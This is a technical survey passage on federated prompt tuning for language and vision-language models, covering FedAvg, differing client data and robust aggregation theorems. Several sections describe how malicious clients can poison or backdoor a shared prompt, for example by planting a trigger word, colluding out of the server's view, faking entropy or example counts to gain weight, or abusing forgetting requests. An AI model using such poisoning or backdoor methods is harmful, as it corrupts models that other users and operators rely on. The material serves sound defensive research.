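# Federated in-context learning and prompt tuning with differing data and malicious clients

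## How clients tune a shared prompt and what a malicious client can do

In federated prompt tuning, several organisations or devices jointly improve an AI model's prompt without sharing their data. A prompt is the instruction, solved examples, or both that a model receives along with the question it has to answer. Finding a good prompt usually takes labelled data. A bank, a hospital or a phone user may have too little of this data, and may be unwilling or unable to share it. Each participant, or client, therefore looks for a better prompt using its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into one shared prompt and sends that back. Two difficulties are that the clients' data differ and that the server cannot see whether a client did its part honestly.

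### Three ways to improve a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this ability in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a task description and typically 10 to 100 solved examples, followed by a new case to complete. The weights did not change, so the examples affected only how the model processed that input.

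The running example is a small sentiment task adapted from *AsynDBT* (Ma, Dou and colleagues, 2026). The prompt contains three questions, each about whether a sentence is positive or negative. The first two are examples with answers, "I am happy" (positive) and "I am angry" (negative). The third is about a new sentence, "I am hungry", and its answer is left blank. Each question is followed by the word "Note:" and an empty slot. A client who wants better answers can change the examples, fill the slot, or, with enough access to the model, put something other than words in front of the input.

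Choosing the in-context examples is the most direct of these. A client with a hundred labelled sentences can draw two at random, pick the ones closest in meaning to the new sentence, or remove near-duplicates so that the examples are more varied. It can also learn which examples to choose. Ma and colleagues give every candidate example a probability, draw one example per class, and adjust the probabilities according to how well the model then answers.

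Filling the slot means choosing a prompt fragment, a short run of ordinary words. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, worked out how to do this for a black-box model, one that the client can query but not open. Each position $i$ in the fragment has its own list of probabilities $p_i$ over 50 to 200 candidate words. The client draws $I$ complete fragments $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(I)}$, queries the model with each, and records the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is high when the answers are wrong. It then estimates in which direction to move the probabilities:

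$$g_i=\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\left(\mathcal{L}(T^{(k)})-\bar{\mathcal{L}}\right)\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)})$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss over the $I$ fragments and $t_i^{(k)}$ is the word in position $i$ of fragment $k$. A step against $g_i$ makes words from better-than-average fragments more likely and words from worse ones less likely. A final correction keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 and makes them sum to 1.

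Learned prompt fragments rarely make sense. In a test of grammatical judgement, one that began "as time game second family group" turned a wrong answer into a right one. On SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences, the language model RoBERTa-large scored 77.2% with a handwritten prompt, 82.8% with in-context examples and 87.6% with a learned fragment. The largest GPT-3 model scored 86.7%, 87.2% and 89.3% in the same order, but scores varied by about three points from run to run, so that ordering could be chance. These models are several generations old. Because a useful fragment can look like nonsense, a person who reads one during federated tuning cannot easily tell whether it is sound.

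A soft prompt need not correspond to words. A language model first turns each word of its input into a vector. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) placed a few extra vectors in front of those and adjusted them by gradient descent, the standard training method, while keeping the model itself frozen. For a version of the T5 model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. At that model size, soft prompts performed as well as retraining every weight on a suite of eight language tasks. However, the client needs gradients from inside the model, and commercial services generally accept only text, so research on soft prompts slowed once many leading models were closed, according to the survey *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024).

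### One federated round

The procedure for combining the clients' work, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), predates prompt tuning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for whole neural networks. One round of FedAvg on a prompt runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current shared prompt $w_t$ to the clients, or to a random selection of them.
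2. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and tunes it on its own $n_k$ private examples, which gives $w_{t+1}^{k}$.
3. The client sends $w_{t+1}^{k}$ to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server takes the average, weighted by the amount of data each client holds:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{R}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

$R$ is the number of clients taking part, and $n$ is the total number of their examples. Suppose two clients are tuning the note in the sentiment prompt. The first has 300 labelled sentences and, after tuning, assigns the word "overall" a probability of 0.6 in the first position. The second has 100 sentences and assigns it 0.2. The shared probability is ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.5, and both clients start the next round from that value.

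The common starting point matters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random weights, and the result performed poorly. When both networks started from the same weights, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTFL*, carried the scheme over to soft prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Soft prompts are only one of the things that clients can send, and the kind of message affects both what the server can do with it and how far a single bad message reaches:

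- *Soft-prompt vectors.* The server can average them. Nothing in their form limits how large a number may be, so under plain averaging one extreme message can drag the shared prompt anywhere.
- *Word probabilities.* *Efficient Federated Prompt Tuning for Black-box Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) and AsynDBT both tune these. The server can average them too, and can check that they are valid probabilities. A client with a quarter of the total weight can then shift the probability of any one word by at most a quarter in a round.
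- *Context vectors.* These are internal vectors that a model computes while processing examples, and that can stand in for the examples later. As messages they behave much like soft prompts.
- *Text.* A client may send a fragment, a solved example or an answer in plain words. Sentences have no average, so the server has to select, join, vote, or ask a model to merge them.

A malicious client can also exploit the weights $n_k/n$. The server never receives the examples, so a client can increase its weight by overstating how many it has, unless the server caps the count or weights all clients equally.

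### When the clients' data differ

Averaging is easiest to justify when every client's examples are a random sample from the same source. Each client's loss then equals, in expectation, the loss over all clients' data, so their updates move the prompt in roughly the same direction. McMahan and colleagues call the data non-IID when this assumption doesn't hold, and they allow for a client's loss to be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

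The simplest case is when clients have no classes in common. Suppose one client in the sentiment task holds only positive sentences and another holds only negative ones. Each client can fit its own data perfectly with a prompt that makes the model give the same answer every time, "positive" for the first client and "negative" for the second. Both clients are honest and have done what the server asked, but their messages push the model toward opposite answers, and neither prompt is useful alone. Guo and colleagues test a setting of this type, with many image classes and no class shared between two clients.

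How much differing data slows training depends on the task. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by digit and dealt them out so that most of 100 clients held only two of the ten digits. Under one setting of FedAvg, the network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 when they shuffled the images first. But a model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays reached its target in 41 rounds when each client held the lines of one role, and in 192 when the lines were shuffled and dealt evenly. They guess that a few roles with very many lines made local training more productive. Both experiments trained whole networks, so they are only a rough guide to prompt tuning.

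### What a malicious client may do

Ma and colleagues use a threat model common in this literature. Of $R$ clients, $B$ are malicious and the other $R-B$ are honest. The malicious clients may collude and may send the server any message, and the server does not know in advance which clients they are. Computer scientists call such clients Byzantine, a term from older work on unreliable distributed systems. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) also lets the malicious clients see everything that passes between the honest clients and the server. Few real attackers could do all this. Researchers assume it because a defence that holds against such attackers also holds against anything weaker, including faulty hardware.

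A server might trust messages that agree with one another, but malicious clients can collude to make theirs agree. *BadPromptFL* (2025) describes an attack on shared prompts in which malicious clients coordinate out of the server's view and return to the next round with common material.

A weaker attacker, studied in *FedPrompt* (2022), controls one or more clients but alters only their local training examples. These clients still run the prescribed tuning, so they can send only messages that honest tuning on some dataset could have produced. An attacker who writes the messages directly can send those and others. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the two attacks under plain averaging on a handwriting-recognition task, where accuracy without an attack was 83.4%. Accuracy fell to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients corrupted their data, and to 73.4% when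 only 0.01% tampered with their messages.

Theoretical results on the gap are more mixed. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that for a large class of training problems the best achievable error is of the same order whether attackers corrupt their data or send arbitrary messages. Boudou and colleagues found that the guarantees for performance on new data are strictly worse when messages can be arbitrary, so testing a defence only against corrupted data is still the easier test. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how well training minimises its loss and the second concerns how well the outcome carries over to unseen cases.

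The size of $B$ is also disputed. Experiments often make a quarter of the clients malicious, as *SABRE-FL* (2025) does for shared prompts. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that for a phone keyboard with a billion installations, an attacker would need to control 250 million devices. They also doubt that tampering is a major risk among a few dozen banks or hospitals bound by contract. The first objection seems right for very large deployments but is weaker for a consortium of eight firms, where a quarter is two. Whether contracts would restrain those two depends on the firms rather than the algorithm.

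### General damage and backdoors

A malicious client may try to make the shared prompt worse for everyone, which many papers call an untargeted attack. In the sentiment task, this pushes the model's answers towards random guessing. Alternatively, the client may plant a backdoor by choosing a trigger, such as an unusual word, and a target answer, such as "positive". The model then labels any sentence containing that word "positive", however negative it is, but still labels other sentences correctly.

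Two measurements distinguish general damage from a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. General damage lowers clean accuracy compared with a run without attackers. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate but barely changes clean accuracy, so a server that tests the shared prompt only on inputs without a trigger will probably miss it.

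The attack success rate needs a baseline. If the attacker's target label is "positive" and half the triggered sentences are truly positive, a prompt that classifies every sentence correctly already scores 50%. It is safer to count only sentences whose true label differs from the target, or to report the rate for an unattacked prompt as well.

### Unusual or malicious?

The central difficulty is that an honest client with unusual data and a malicious client can send the same message. Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, are tuning the note in the sentiment prompt. Eight report a probability of 0.1 for some word and two report 0.9. If the two are the attackers, the honest average is 0.1. If the two are honest and serve customers who write in an unusual way, and the attackers are among the eight, copying the majority, the honest average is (6 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.3. The server receives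 the same messages in both cases and must give the same output, so its error is at least 0.1 in one of them, whatever formula it uses. Farhadkhani and colleagues build their lower bound for differing data on a pair of cases like this. Robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule meant to stay near the honest clients' average, can limit the error but cannot remove it. It can also discard honest clients. Boudou and colleagues constructed a case in which the honest clients fall into two equal camps and at least a third of all clients are malicious. A rule that keeps the most mutually consistent messages then discards one honest camp entirely and keeps the attackers.

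## Measurements without attackers: what differing data do to a shared prompt

When every client is honest, an experimenter can split the same examples among the clients evenly and then unevenly, and attribute any loss of accuracy to the difference in their data. Most of these measurements use image classification with CLIP, and one large study uses text. In the earliest study, the losses range from zero to about 16 points. Later papers report much larger losses, which probably have other causes.

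### How experimenters make data differ

Researchers usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. The most extreme common method, called a pathological or disjoint split, gives each client classes that no other client has.

A Dirichlet split divides the examples of each class among the clients according to random shares, one per client, that sum to 1. The experimenter sets a parameter, $\beta$, that controls how uneven the shares tend to be, with smaller values giving more uneven shares. If two clients divide one class, the chance that one of them receives more than nine tenths of it is about 0.2% at $\beta=5$, 41% at $\beta=0.5$ and 81% at $\beta=0.1$. *FOCoOp* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used all three values, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

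Clients can also hold the same classes but different-looking images, such as photographs at one client and sketches at another. *An Empirical Study of Federated Prompt Learning for Vision Language Model* (2025) calls this domain shift, as opposed to label skew, where the mix of classes differs. Some experiments combine the two. For example, *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026) divides each style of image among three clients with $\beta$ set to 0.05 or 0.1.

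### What plain averaging loses

Guo and colleagues made the first comparison for CLIP. They averaged soft prompts under two conditions, with all clients holding the same classes and with no class in common, and did the same for a whole image model that the clients retrained. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the same type of image encoder throughout:

| Dataset | Prompt, same classes | Prompt, disjoint classes | Whole model, same classes | Whole model, disjoint classes |
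|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 94.7 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 29.9 |
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 92.9 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 25.3 |
| Flowers102 | 90.5 | 74.8 | 91.9 | 24.5 |
| Food101 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 76.7 | 23.8 |

When no two clients had a class in common, retraining the whole model failed badly, while prompt tuning lost almost nothing on two datasets and 16 points on flowers. This is probably because CLIP already recognises most of these classes. A client that tunes only the prompt cannot erase the frozen model's ability to recognise classes missing from that client's data. Letting 10% or 20% of the classes appear at more than one client made little difference, and 50% helped slightly.

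Differences in image style seem to matter less than differences in classes. Liao and colleagues gave each client images in one style from DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches and paintings, and tested on a style no client held. Plain prompt averaging reached 86.7%, one point below their own more elaborate method.

### A shared prompt or a personal one

A client can also tune the shared prompt further on its own data, which usually improves results on its own task and worsens them on other tasks. Collins, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Profit*, measured both effects with PaLM, a language model with 8 billion weights. They divided a collection of language tasks among 3,520 training clients in three ways, varying how much the clients' data differed. At the highest level of difference, a client typically held a single task, such as one translation exercise. At the middle level it held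 about 118 tasks of one type, and at the lowest about 640 tasks of 50 types.

After 300 rounds of federated training, 32 new clients with unfamiliar types of task each tuned the shared prompt on 256 examples. Collins and colleagues scored the resulting personal prompts from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers, once on the client's own task and once on a mixture of all the test clients' tasks. With a large step size, the prompts reached 0.32 on their own tasks within 10 passes over the data, and the score on the mixture fell to 0.15. A much smaller step size took 64 passes to reach the same 0.32, but the mixture score stayed at 0.19 or above. (The "robustness" in the paper's full title refers to this kind of forgetting and has nothing to do with attackers.)

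Two corrections that require little computation improved the trade-off for clients that could run only 10 passes. One adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the personal prompt $P_i$ moves away from the shared prompt $P_{\text{glob}}$. The other tunes the personal prompt without a penalty and then takes a weighted average of the two prompts, $\alpha P_i+(1-\alpha)P_{\text{glob}}$. Collins and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a client could pick the better of its two prompts for each input. Both scores rose, eliminating the trade-off. No client can do this in practice because it would need to know the right answer first, but the result is a good reason to keep both prompts and learn when to use each.

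Whether a personal prompt helps depends on how strongly the data differ. FedOTP, an earlier method, gives each client one prompt that the server averages and one that never leaves the client. In tests by Liao and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, it scored 90.7% under disjoint classes against 69.4% for plain averaging. With more similar data it fell behind, scoring 68.4% against 75.7% at $\beta=0.5$ and trailing by almost nine points at $\beta=5$. FedOTP probably does best where the data differ most because each client is tested on its own kind of data, and a client with a tenth of the classes has far fewer to tell apart. The advantage becomes a disadvantage on images from other clients. Wang and colleagues found that FedOTP classified 91.4% of a client's own texture images correctly and only 11.6% of everyone else's, although they also added privacy noise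 to every method.

### Sharing only part of the prompt

The method of Wang and colleagues, called FedSEPT, tries to keep both abilities. Each client has four soft prompts, known as experts. Expert $m$ at client $k$ is

$$P_k^m=A_k^m B_0+R_k$$

The client sends only the matrix $A_k^m$, which has 16 × 16 entries. $B_0$, with 16 × 512 entries, is the same for every client and never changes. The residual $R_k$, a full-sized correction, stays on the client, as does the router, a small network that sets the weight of each expert's answer for each image. Averaging works because $B_0$ is fixed. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so averaging the $A$ matrices would be meaningless if each client learned its own $B$. The server weights clients by their number of examples, as in FedAvg. A client uploads 1,024 numbers per round, compared with 8,192 for one ordinary prompt of the same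 length.

On OxfordPets with disjoint classes, FedSEPT scored 97.6% on a client's own test images and 84.0% on other clients' test images, while plain averaging scored 68.0% and 65.5%. On CIFAR-100 with 100 clients and $\beta=0.1$, accuracy on a client's own images rose from 61.4% to 77.5%, but accuracy on other clients' images fell from 61.5% to 58.7%.

Privacy noise makes the size of these gains hard to interpret. Clients in all the compared methods add random noise to what they share, so that a curious server cannot learn much about any one image. The total noise grows with the number of values shared, so a method that shares an eighth as many values has an advantage unrelated to differing data. The gains also depend heavily on the private residual. Without it, accuracy on OxfordPets dropped to 74.9% on a client's own images and 72.1% on others', about three points below a single ordinary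 prompt in the same comparison (78.1% and 75.2%).

FOCoOp gives every class its own prompts, one global and one local. A client classifies with the mixture $(1-\rho)\,t^{\text{local}}+\rho\,t^{\text{global}}$ and sends only the global ones. It also sends a set of "outside" prompts, which it has trained not to match its images and which help it to notice images that belong to no known class. The server averages the global prompts class by class:

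$$t_c=\sum_{k}\frac{n_{k,c}}{\sum_j n_{j,c}}\,t_{k,c}$$

Here $n_{k,c}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ at client $k$. In the sentiment task, a client with only positive sentences would not influence the prompt for "negative", which removes the conflict between one-sided clients.

What is foreign to one client may be an ordinary class at another, so the server looks for outside prompts that lie close to the global ones and blends them in. It returns the most distant ones to the clients as the new outside prompts. On CIFAR-100, Liao and colleagues report 82.4% accuracy at $\beta=0.1$, against 71.2% for plain averaging. The gap was smaller at $\beta=5$, with 77.7% against 74.9%. Without the blending step, accuracy at $\beta=0.1$ was 78.7%.

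Their largest gap, 95.5% for FOCoOp against 11.9% for plain averaging on Food101 with disjoint classes, should carry little weight. Guo and colleagues had measured 85.9% for plain averaging on the same dataset, also with disjoint classes, and Wang and colleagues obtained 73.8% even with privacy noise. The three groups used different training settings, and the 11.9% probably reflects a run that failed to train rather than the effect of differing data. Baselines rerun by a competitor can misrepresent how much accuracy plain averaging loses.

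### Choosing whom to average with

The server can also send each client a different average instead of dividing the prompt. *FedRAPP* (Hasan, Iftee and colleagues, 2026) does this for clients that have no labels and tune their prompts on the images they have to classify. The images stay local, but each client uploads its whole tuned prompt and the average entropy of its predictions before and after tuning. Entropy is higher when the model is less certain which class is right.

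The server gives client $j$ a reliability score:

$$r_j=z(D_j)-0.5\,z(H_j)-0.25\,z(Q_j)$$

$D_j$ is the fall in entropy, $H_j$ is the entropy that remains, and $Q_j$ measures how far the prompt moved. The function $z$ expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the average client. The server then compares the directions in which prompts moved. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the changes at clients $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, client $j$ receives the weight

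$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}+r_j}}{\sum_{\ell}e^{s_{i\ell}+r_\ell}}$$

in the average made for client $i$. The server applies these weights to a running average of each client's recent prompts, so that one odd batch of images has less effect. Client $i$'s next prompt is 40% its own and 60% this weighted average.

With ten clients and no classes in common, clients that tuned alone averaged 66.5% over nine datasets. Plain averaging lowered this to 65.2%, while FedRAPP raised it to 67.7%. On Caltech101, plain averaging helped the weakest clients and hurt several of the strongest. Hasan and colleagues chose their settings using three of the nine datasets, and on the other six, FedRAPP's gain over tuning alone is only about 0.8 points.

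The paper also tests DART, a tuning method with a separate text prompt for each class and a prompt inside the image encoder. When the clients' data differed, accuracy fell from 66.0% without sharing to 27.8% with plain averaging, and FedRAPP raised it only to 36.9%. When their data were alike, plain averaging still reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 26.1%. Differing data therefore cannot be the main cause of the collapse, although the paper attributes it mainly to averaging class prompts among clients with different classes. It seems more likely that averaging makes these prompts ineffective even when clients have similar data.

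### What these designs would offer a malicious client

None of these studies includes a malicious client. Wang and colleagues come closest, with a curious server and outsiders who try to infer private data, but these attackers read messages without altering them. The reasoning below is based on the published formulas, and none of these papers has tested it.

Keeping part of the prompt local should limit how much a malicious client can change it. In FOCoOp with $\rho=0.2$, one of the values Liao and colleagues tried, the prompt an honest client uses moves only a fifth as far as the global prompt does. In FedSEPT, false messages can shift each prompt vector only along the 16 directions, out of 512, that $B_0$ allows. But neither design limits the size of a message, so an attacker could compensate by sending larger numbers unless the server caps them.

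Further local tuning offers limited protection against a malicious shared prompt. *Profit* starts personal prompts from the shared prompt, and its penalty against forgetting would also keep them close to whatever an attacker had put there. Backdoors are even harder to remove this way, because an honest client's examples don't contain the trigger and so don't train the prompt to respond to it differently. New clients without data of their own have only the shared prompt.

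If a method weights clients by similarity or reliability, an attacker can try to fake either. An attacker who sees the honest messages can move its prompt in a similar direction, and the server in FedRAPP has no images with which to check the entropy figures that clients report. Suppose nine honest clients report the same fall in entropy, a tenth falsely reports a much larger one, and everything else is equal. The tenth client's $z(D_j)$ is then 3 and the others' is −⅓, which gives the tenth 76% of the weight in every client's average, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The running average would slow the effect, but Hasan and colleagues let clients rated as reliable update theirs faster, so the false figure would also shorten the delay.

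Overstating the number of examples gives a client more influence when the server counts them class by class. If honest clients hold 3,000 examples in total but only 20 of some rare class, a client that claims 1,000 examples of that class receives 98% of the weight for that class's prompt in FOCoOp. Under FedAvg, the same claim would give it 25% of the weight for the whole prompt. When clients hold disjoint classes, each client gets all the weight for its own classes without a false claim, and the server has no other client's message to compare with.

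*FedDPG* (Shakeri, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages the clients' versions of a small network that generates a soft prompt for each input text, giving every client equal weight. But when a client asks the system to forget one of its examples, the server replaces the shared network with that client's version, without averaging. A malicious client could use such a request to replace the shared network with one of its choice.

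Accuracy among honest clients is a poor measure of this kind of exposure. FedRAPP and plain averaging differ by 2.5 points in the tests by Hasan and colleagues, but the influence one dishonest client could have differs more than sevenfold in the example above. Measurements with only honest clients are still necessary as a baseline for attack experiments. If an attack on Flowers102 with disjoint classes left the shared prompt at 70% accuracy, comparison with evenly mixed data would suggest 20 points of damage. By the figures of Guo and colleagues, the attackers would account for only about five of those points, and the rest would come from the disjoint classes.

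## Theorems: what robust aggregation can guarantee when honest clients differ

Even when a server cannot tell an unusual client from a malicious one, it can choose an aggregation rule whose error has a provable limit. This limit holds for every message an attacker might send, which no experiment can establish. But the proofs need assumptions about the honest clients, and the limits are often loose. The main result for honest clients with differing data is that, in the worst case, some error remains however long training runs.

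Most of these theorems are about training whole models, where each client sends a gradient, which describes how to change the model to fit that client's data better. The mathematics applies to any list of numbers, so it also covers soft prompts and word probabilities. Let $n$ be the number of clients (not of examples, as in FedAvg), $f$ the number of malicious clients and $x_i$ the message from client $i$.

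### Five rules and ten clients

- The *mean* adds up the messages and divides by $n$. A single malicious client can move it anywhere, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out.
- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each number in the messages separately.
- The *trimmed mean* also treats each number separately. It drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest.
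- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. For a single number it is the same as the ordinary median.
- *Krum* returns one of the messages unchanged. It adds up the squared distances from each message to its nearest neighbours and picks the message with the smallest sum.

Suppose ten clients report the probability of one word in the sentiment prompt. Six honest clients report 0.9, two honest clients report 0.1, and the other two are malicious. The honest average is 0.70, which is what the server would like to recover. The results depend on what the malicious pair reports:

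| Malicious pair reports | Mean | Trimmed mean | Both medians and Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1000 | 200.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the server accepts any number, only the mean is useless. But the two medians and Krum are off by 0.2 in every row because they ignore the two honest clients in the minority. If the server accepts only valid probabilities, the mean is off by at most 0.14.

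### A limit on the error in one round

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave a definition that allows a comparison of such rules. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any messages and for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average message in $S$. The left side is the squared error if the clients in $S$ are the honest ones. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of their messages. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ is better.

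The ten clients show why $\kappa$ cannot be zero. If the malicious pair reports 0.9, the server receives eight reports of 0.9 and two of 0.1. The two clients at 0.1 could be the malicious ones, in which case the honest variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 0.9. But if those two are honest, the correct answer is 0.7 and the rule is off by 0.2. The squared error is then 0.04 and the honest variance is 0.12, so $\kappa$ must be at least 1/3.

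The general proof has the same form. If $n-f$ messages are 0 and $f$ messages are 1, the rule must return 0. When the clients at 1 are honest and $f$ of those at 0 are not, the honest average is $f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

$$\kappa\ge\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

which is 2/(10 − 4) = 1/3 for the ten clients. At $f=n/2$ the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, so no rule can meet the definition when half the clients are malicious.

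A rule that returned 0.8 would have a smaller worst-case error, since it would be off by only 0.1 in either case. The definition excludes this rule by allowing no error when the honest clients agree. This choice is sensible for training, because otherwise attackers could keep pulling the result away after all the honest clients had settled on the same prompt. But it means that $\kappa$ does not simply measure the largest possible error.

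Allouah and colleagues also proved values of $\kappa$ for four of the rules, using a slightly adapted version of Krum. With $q=f/(n-2f)$, these are:

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | 10 clients, 2 malicious | 100 clients, 1 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $6q(1+q)$ | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| Either median | $4(1+q)^2$ | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Krum | $6(1+q)$ | 8.00 | 6.06 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $q$ | 0.33 | 0.01 |

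These guarantees are weak for small groups. With an honest variance of 0.12, the guaranteed limit on error is 0.57 for the trimmed mean and 0.92 for the medians. No valid probability is more than 0.7 away from the honest average, so the medians' limit excludes no valid probability. The actual errors in the example are 0.2 or less. The formulas are more useful for showing how the rules behave as the malicious share shrinks. The trimmed mean improves, while the medians and Krum hardly do.

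### What bucketing and mixing repair

The weakness of the medians and Krum is real, not the result of a loose proof. Suppose 50 honest clients report 0.1, another 50 report 0.9, and a single malicious client reports 0.9. The honest average is 0.5, but the two medians and Krum all return 0.9. One attacker would have the same effect among a million honest clients split equally between the two values. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 0.504.

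These rules can fail even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on a dataset where each digit was rarer than the one before. With the data split unevenly among the clients, the mean reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

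In their remedy, bucketing, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With the two equal camps and groups of two, about half the groups contain one client from each camp and average 0.5, so the median of the group averages is almost certain to be 0.5. In the digit experiment, groups of two raised Krum to 93.3%, the geometric median to 97.3% and the coordinate-wise median to 95.6%.

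Larger groups make the averages more alike, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that groups of $s$ reduce the variance by a factor of $s$ and can multiply the malicious share by up to $s$. With a suitable $s$, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median is proportional to the malicious share times the spread among honest clients. Krum then tolerates a malicious share of just under a quarter, and the geometric median just under half. Their error bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the length of the message, which would be a serious drawback for a soft prompt of 20,000 numbers. Allouah and colleagues later removed that dependence from the median's own guarantee.

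Bucketing cannot help in the ten-client example. When the two malicious clients report 0.9, at least three of the five groups average 0.9 however the server shuffles the clients, so the median stays at 0.9.

Bucketing also depends on a lucky shuffle. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each message with the average of the $n-f$ messages closest to it, counting the message itself, and then applies a robust rule. Mixing helps most against messages far from the honest ones. If the malicious pair in the ten-client example reports 0 or 1000, each of the six clients at 0.9 has the two at 0.1 among its eight nearest neighbours. Mixing changes those six reports to 0.7, which makes the median exactly right. If the pair reports 1, the server averages the six reports with the attackers' instead, and the median becomes 0.925, slightly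 worse than without mixing.

If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, adding mixing gives it one of at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

With 100 clients and one attacker, mixing lowers Krum's guaranteed error bound from 6.06 to 0.57, where lower is better. With ten clients and two attackers, mixing raises the bound from 8 to 18, so the theorem doesn't support using it in a small consortium.

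Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained a digit classifier with 17 clients, four of them malicious, on very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), and tried five attacks. The geometric median's worst accuracy across the attacks was 57.9% alone, 39.8% with bucketing and 75.3% with mixing. For the other three rules, the worst results were 10% to 27% alone, 36% to 43% with bucketing and 70% to 79% with mixing. Training without attackers reached 98%. All these figures are the best accuracy at any point during training, and a server under attack would not know when to stop to get it.

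### Errors that more training cannot remove

The limits so far concern one round. Over many rounds a server might hope that errors cancel, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that they need not, because the server still cannot tell an unusual client from a malicious one. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so that a larger $G^2$ means more different data. For any training algorithm, there are loss functions within that limit for which the final squared gradient is at least

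$$c\cdot\frac{f}{n}\cdot G^2$$

for some fixed constant $c>0$. The gradient here is that of the average honest loss, and it would be zero at a prompt that no small change could improve. The limit does not depend on the number of rounds or on how much computing power the server has. Halving the malicious share halves it, and making the honest gradients half as spread out reduces it to a quarter.

Robust rules come close to this limit. Allouah and colleagues showed that after $T$ rounds, gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule finds a point where the squared gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2+C/T$, where $C$ depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss. The second term approaches zero as $T$ grows, and the first has the same order as the lower limit when $\kappa$ is proportional to $f/n$.

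An important exception arises when one prompt is best for every honest client. All their gradients are zero at that prompt, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach it exactly despite a small share of malicious clients. As training approaches it, the honest clients' gradients become more alike, which leaves an attacker less room to distort the result. Networks large enough to fit all the training data often meet this condition. In the sentiment task, a prompt that makes the model classify every sentence correctly could satisfy both a client with only positive sentences and one with only negative sentences. Whether a short prompt can do that depends largely on what the frozen model has already learned. A few words can be adjusted in far fewer ways than a whole network, so it seems unsafe to count on this exception for prompts.

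### Fewer than half may already be too many

A fixed limit on the variance of the gradients is a demanding assumption. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a case with two honest clients and one adjustable number $\theta$. The first client's gradient is $\theta$ and the second's is always 0, because its loss does not depend on $\theta$ at all. The variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the variance grow with the average honest gradient:

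$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla L_i-\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}\|^2$$

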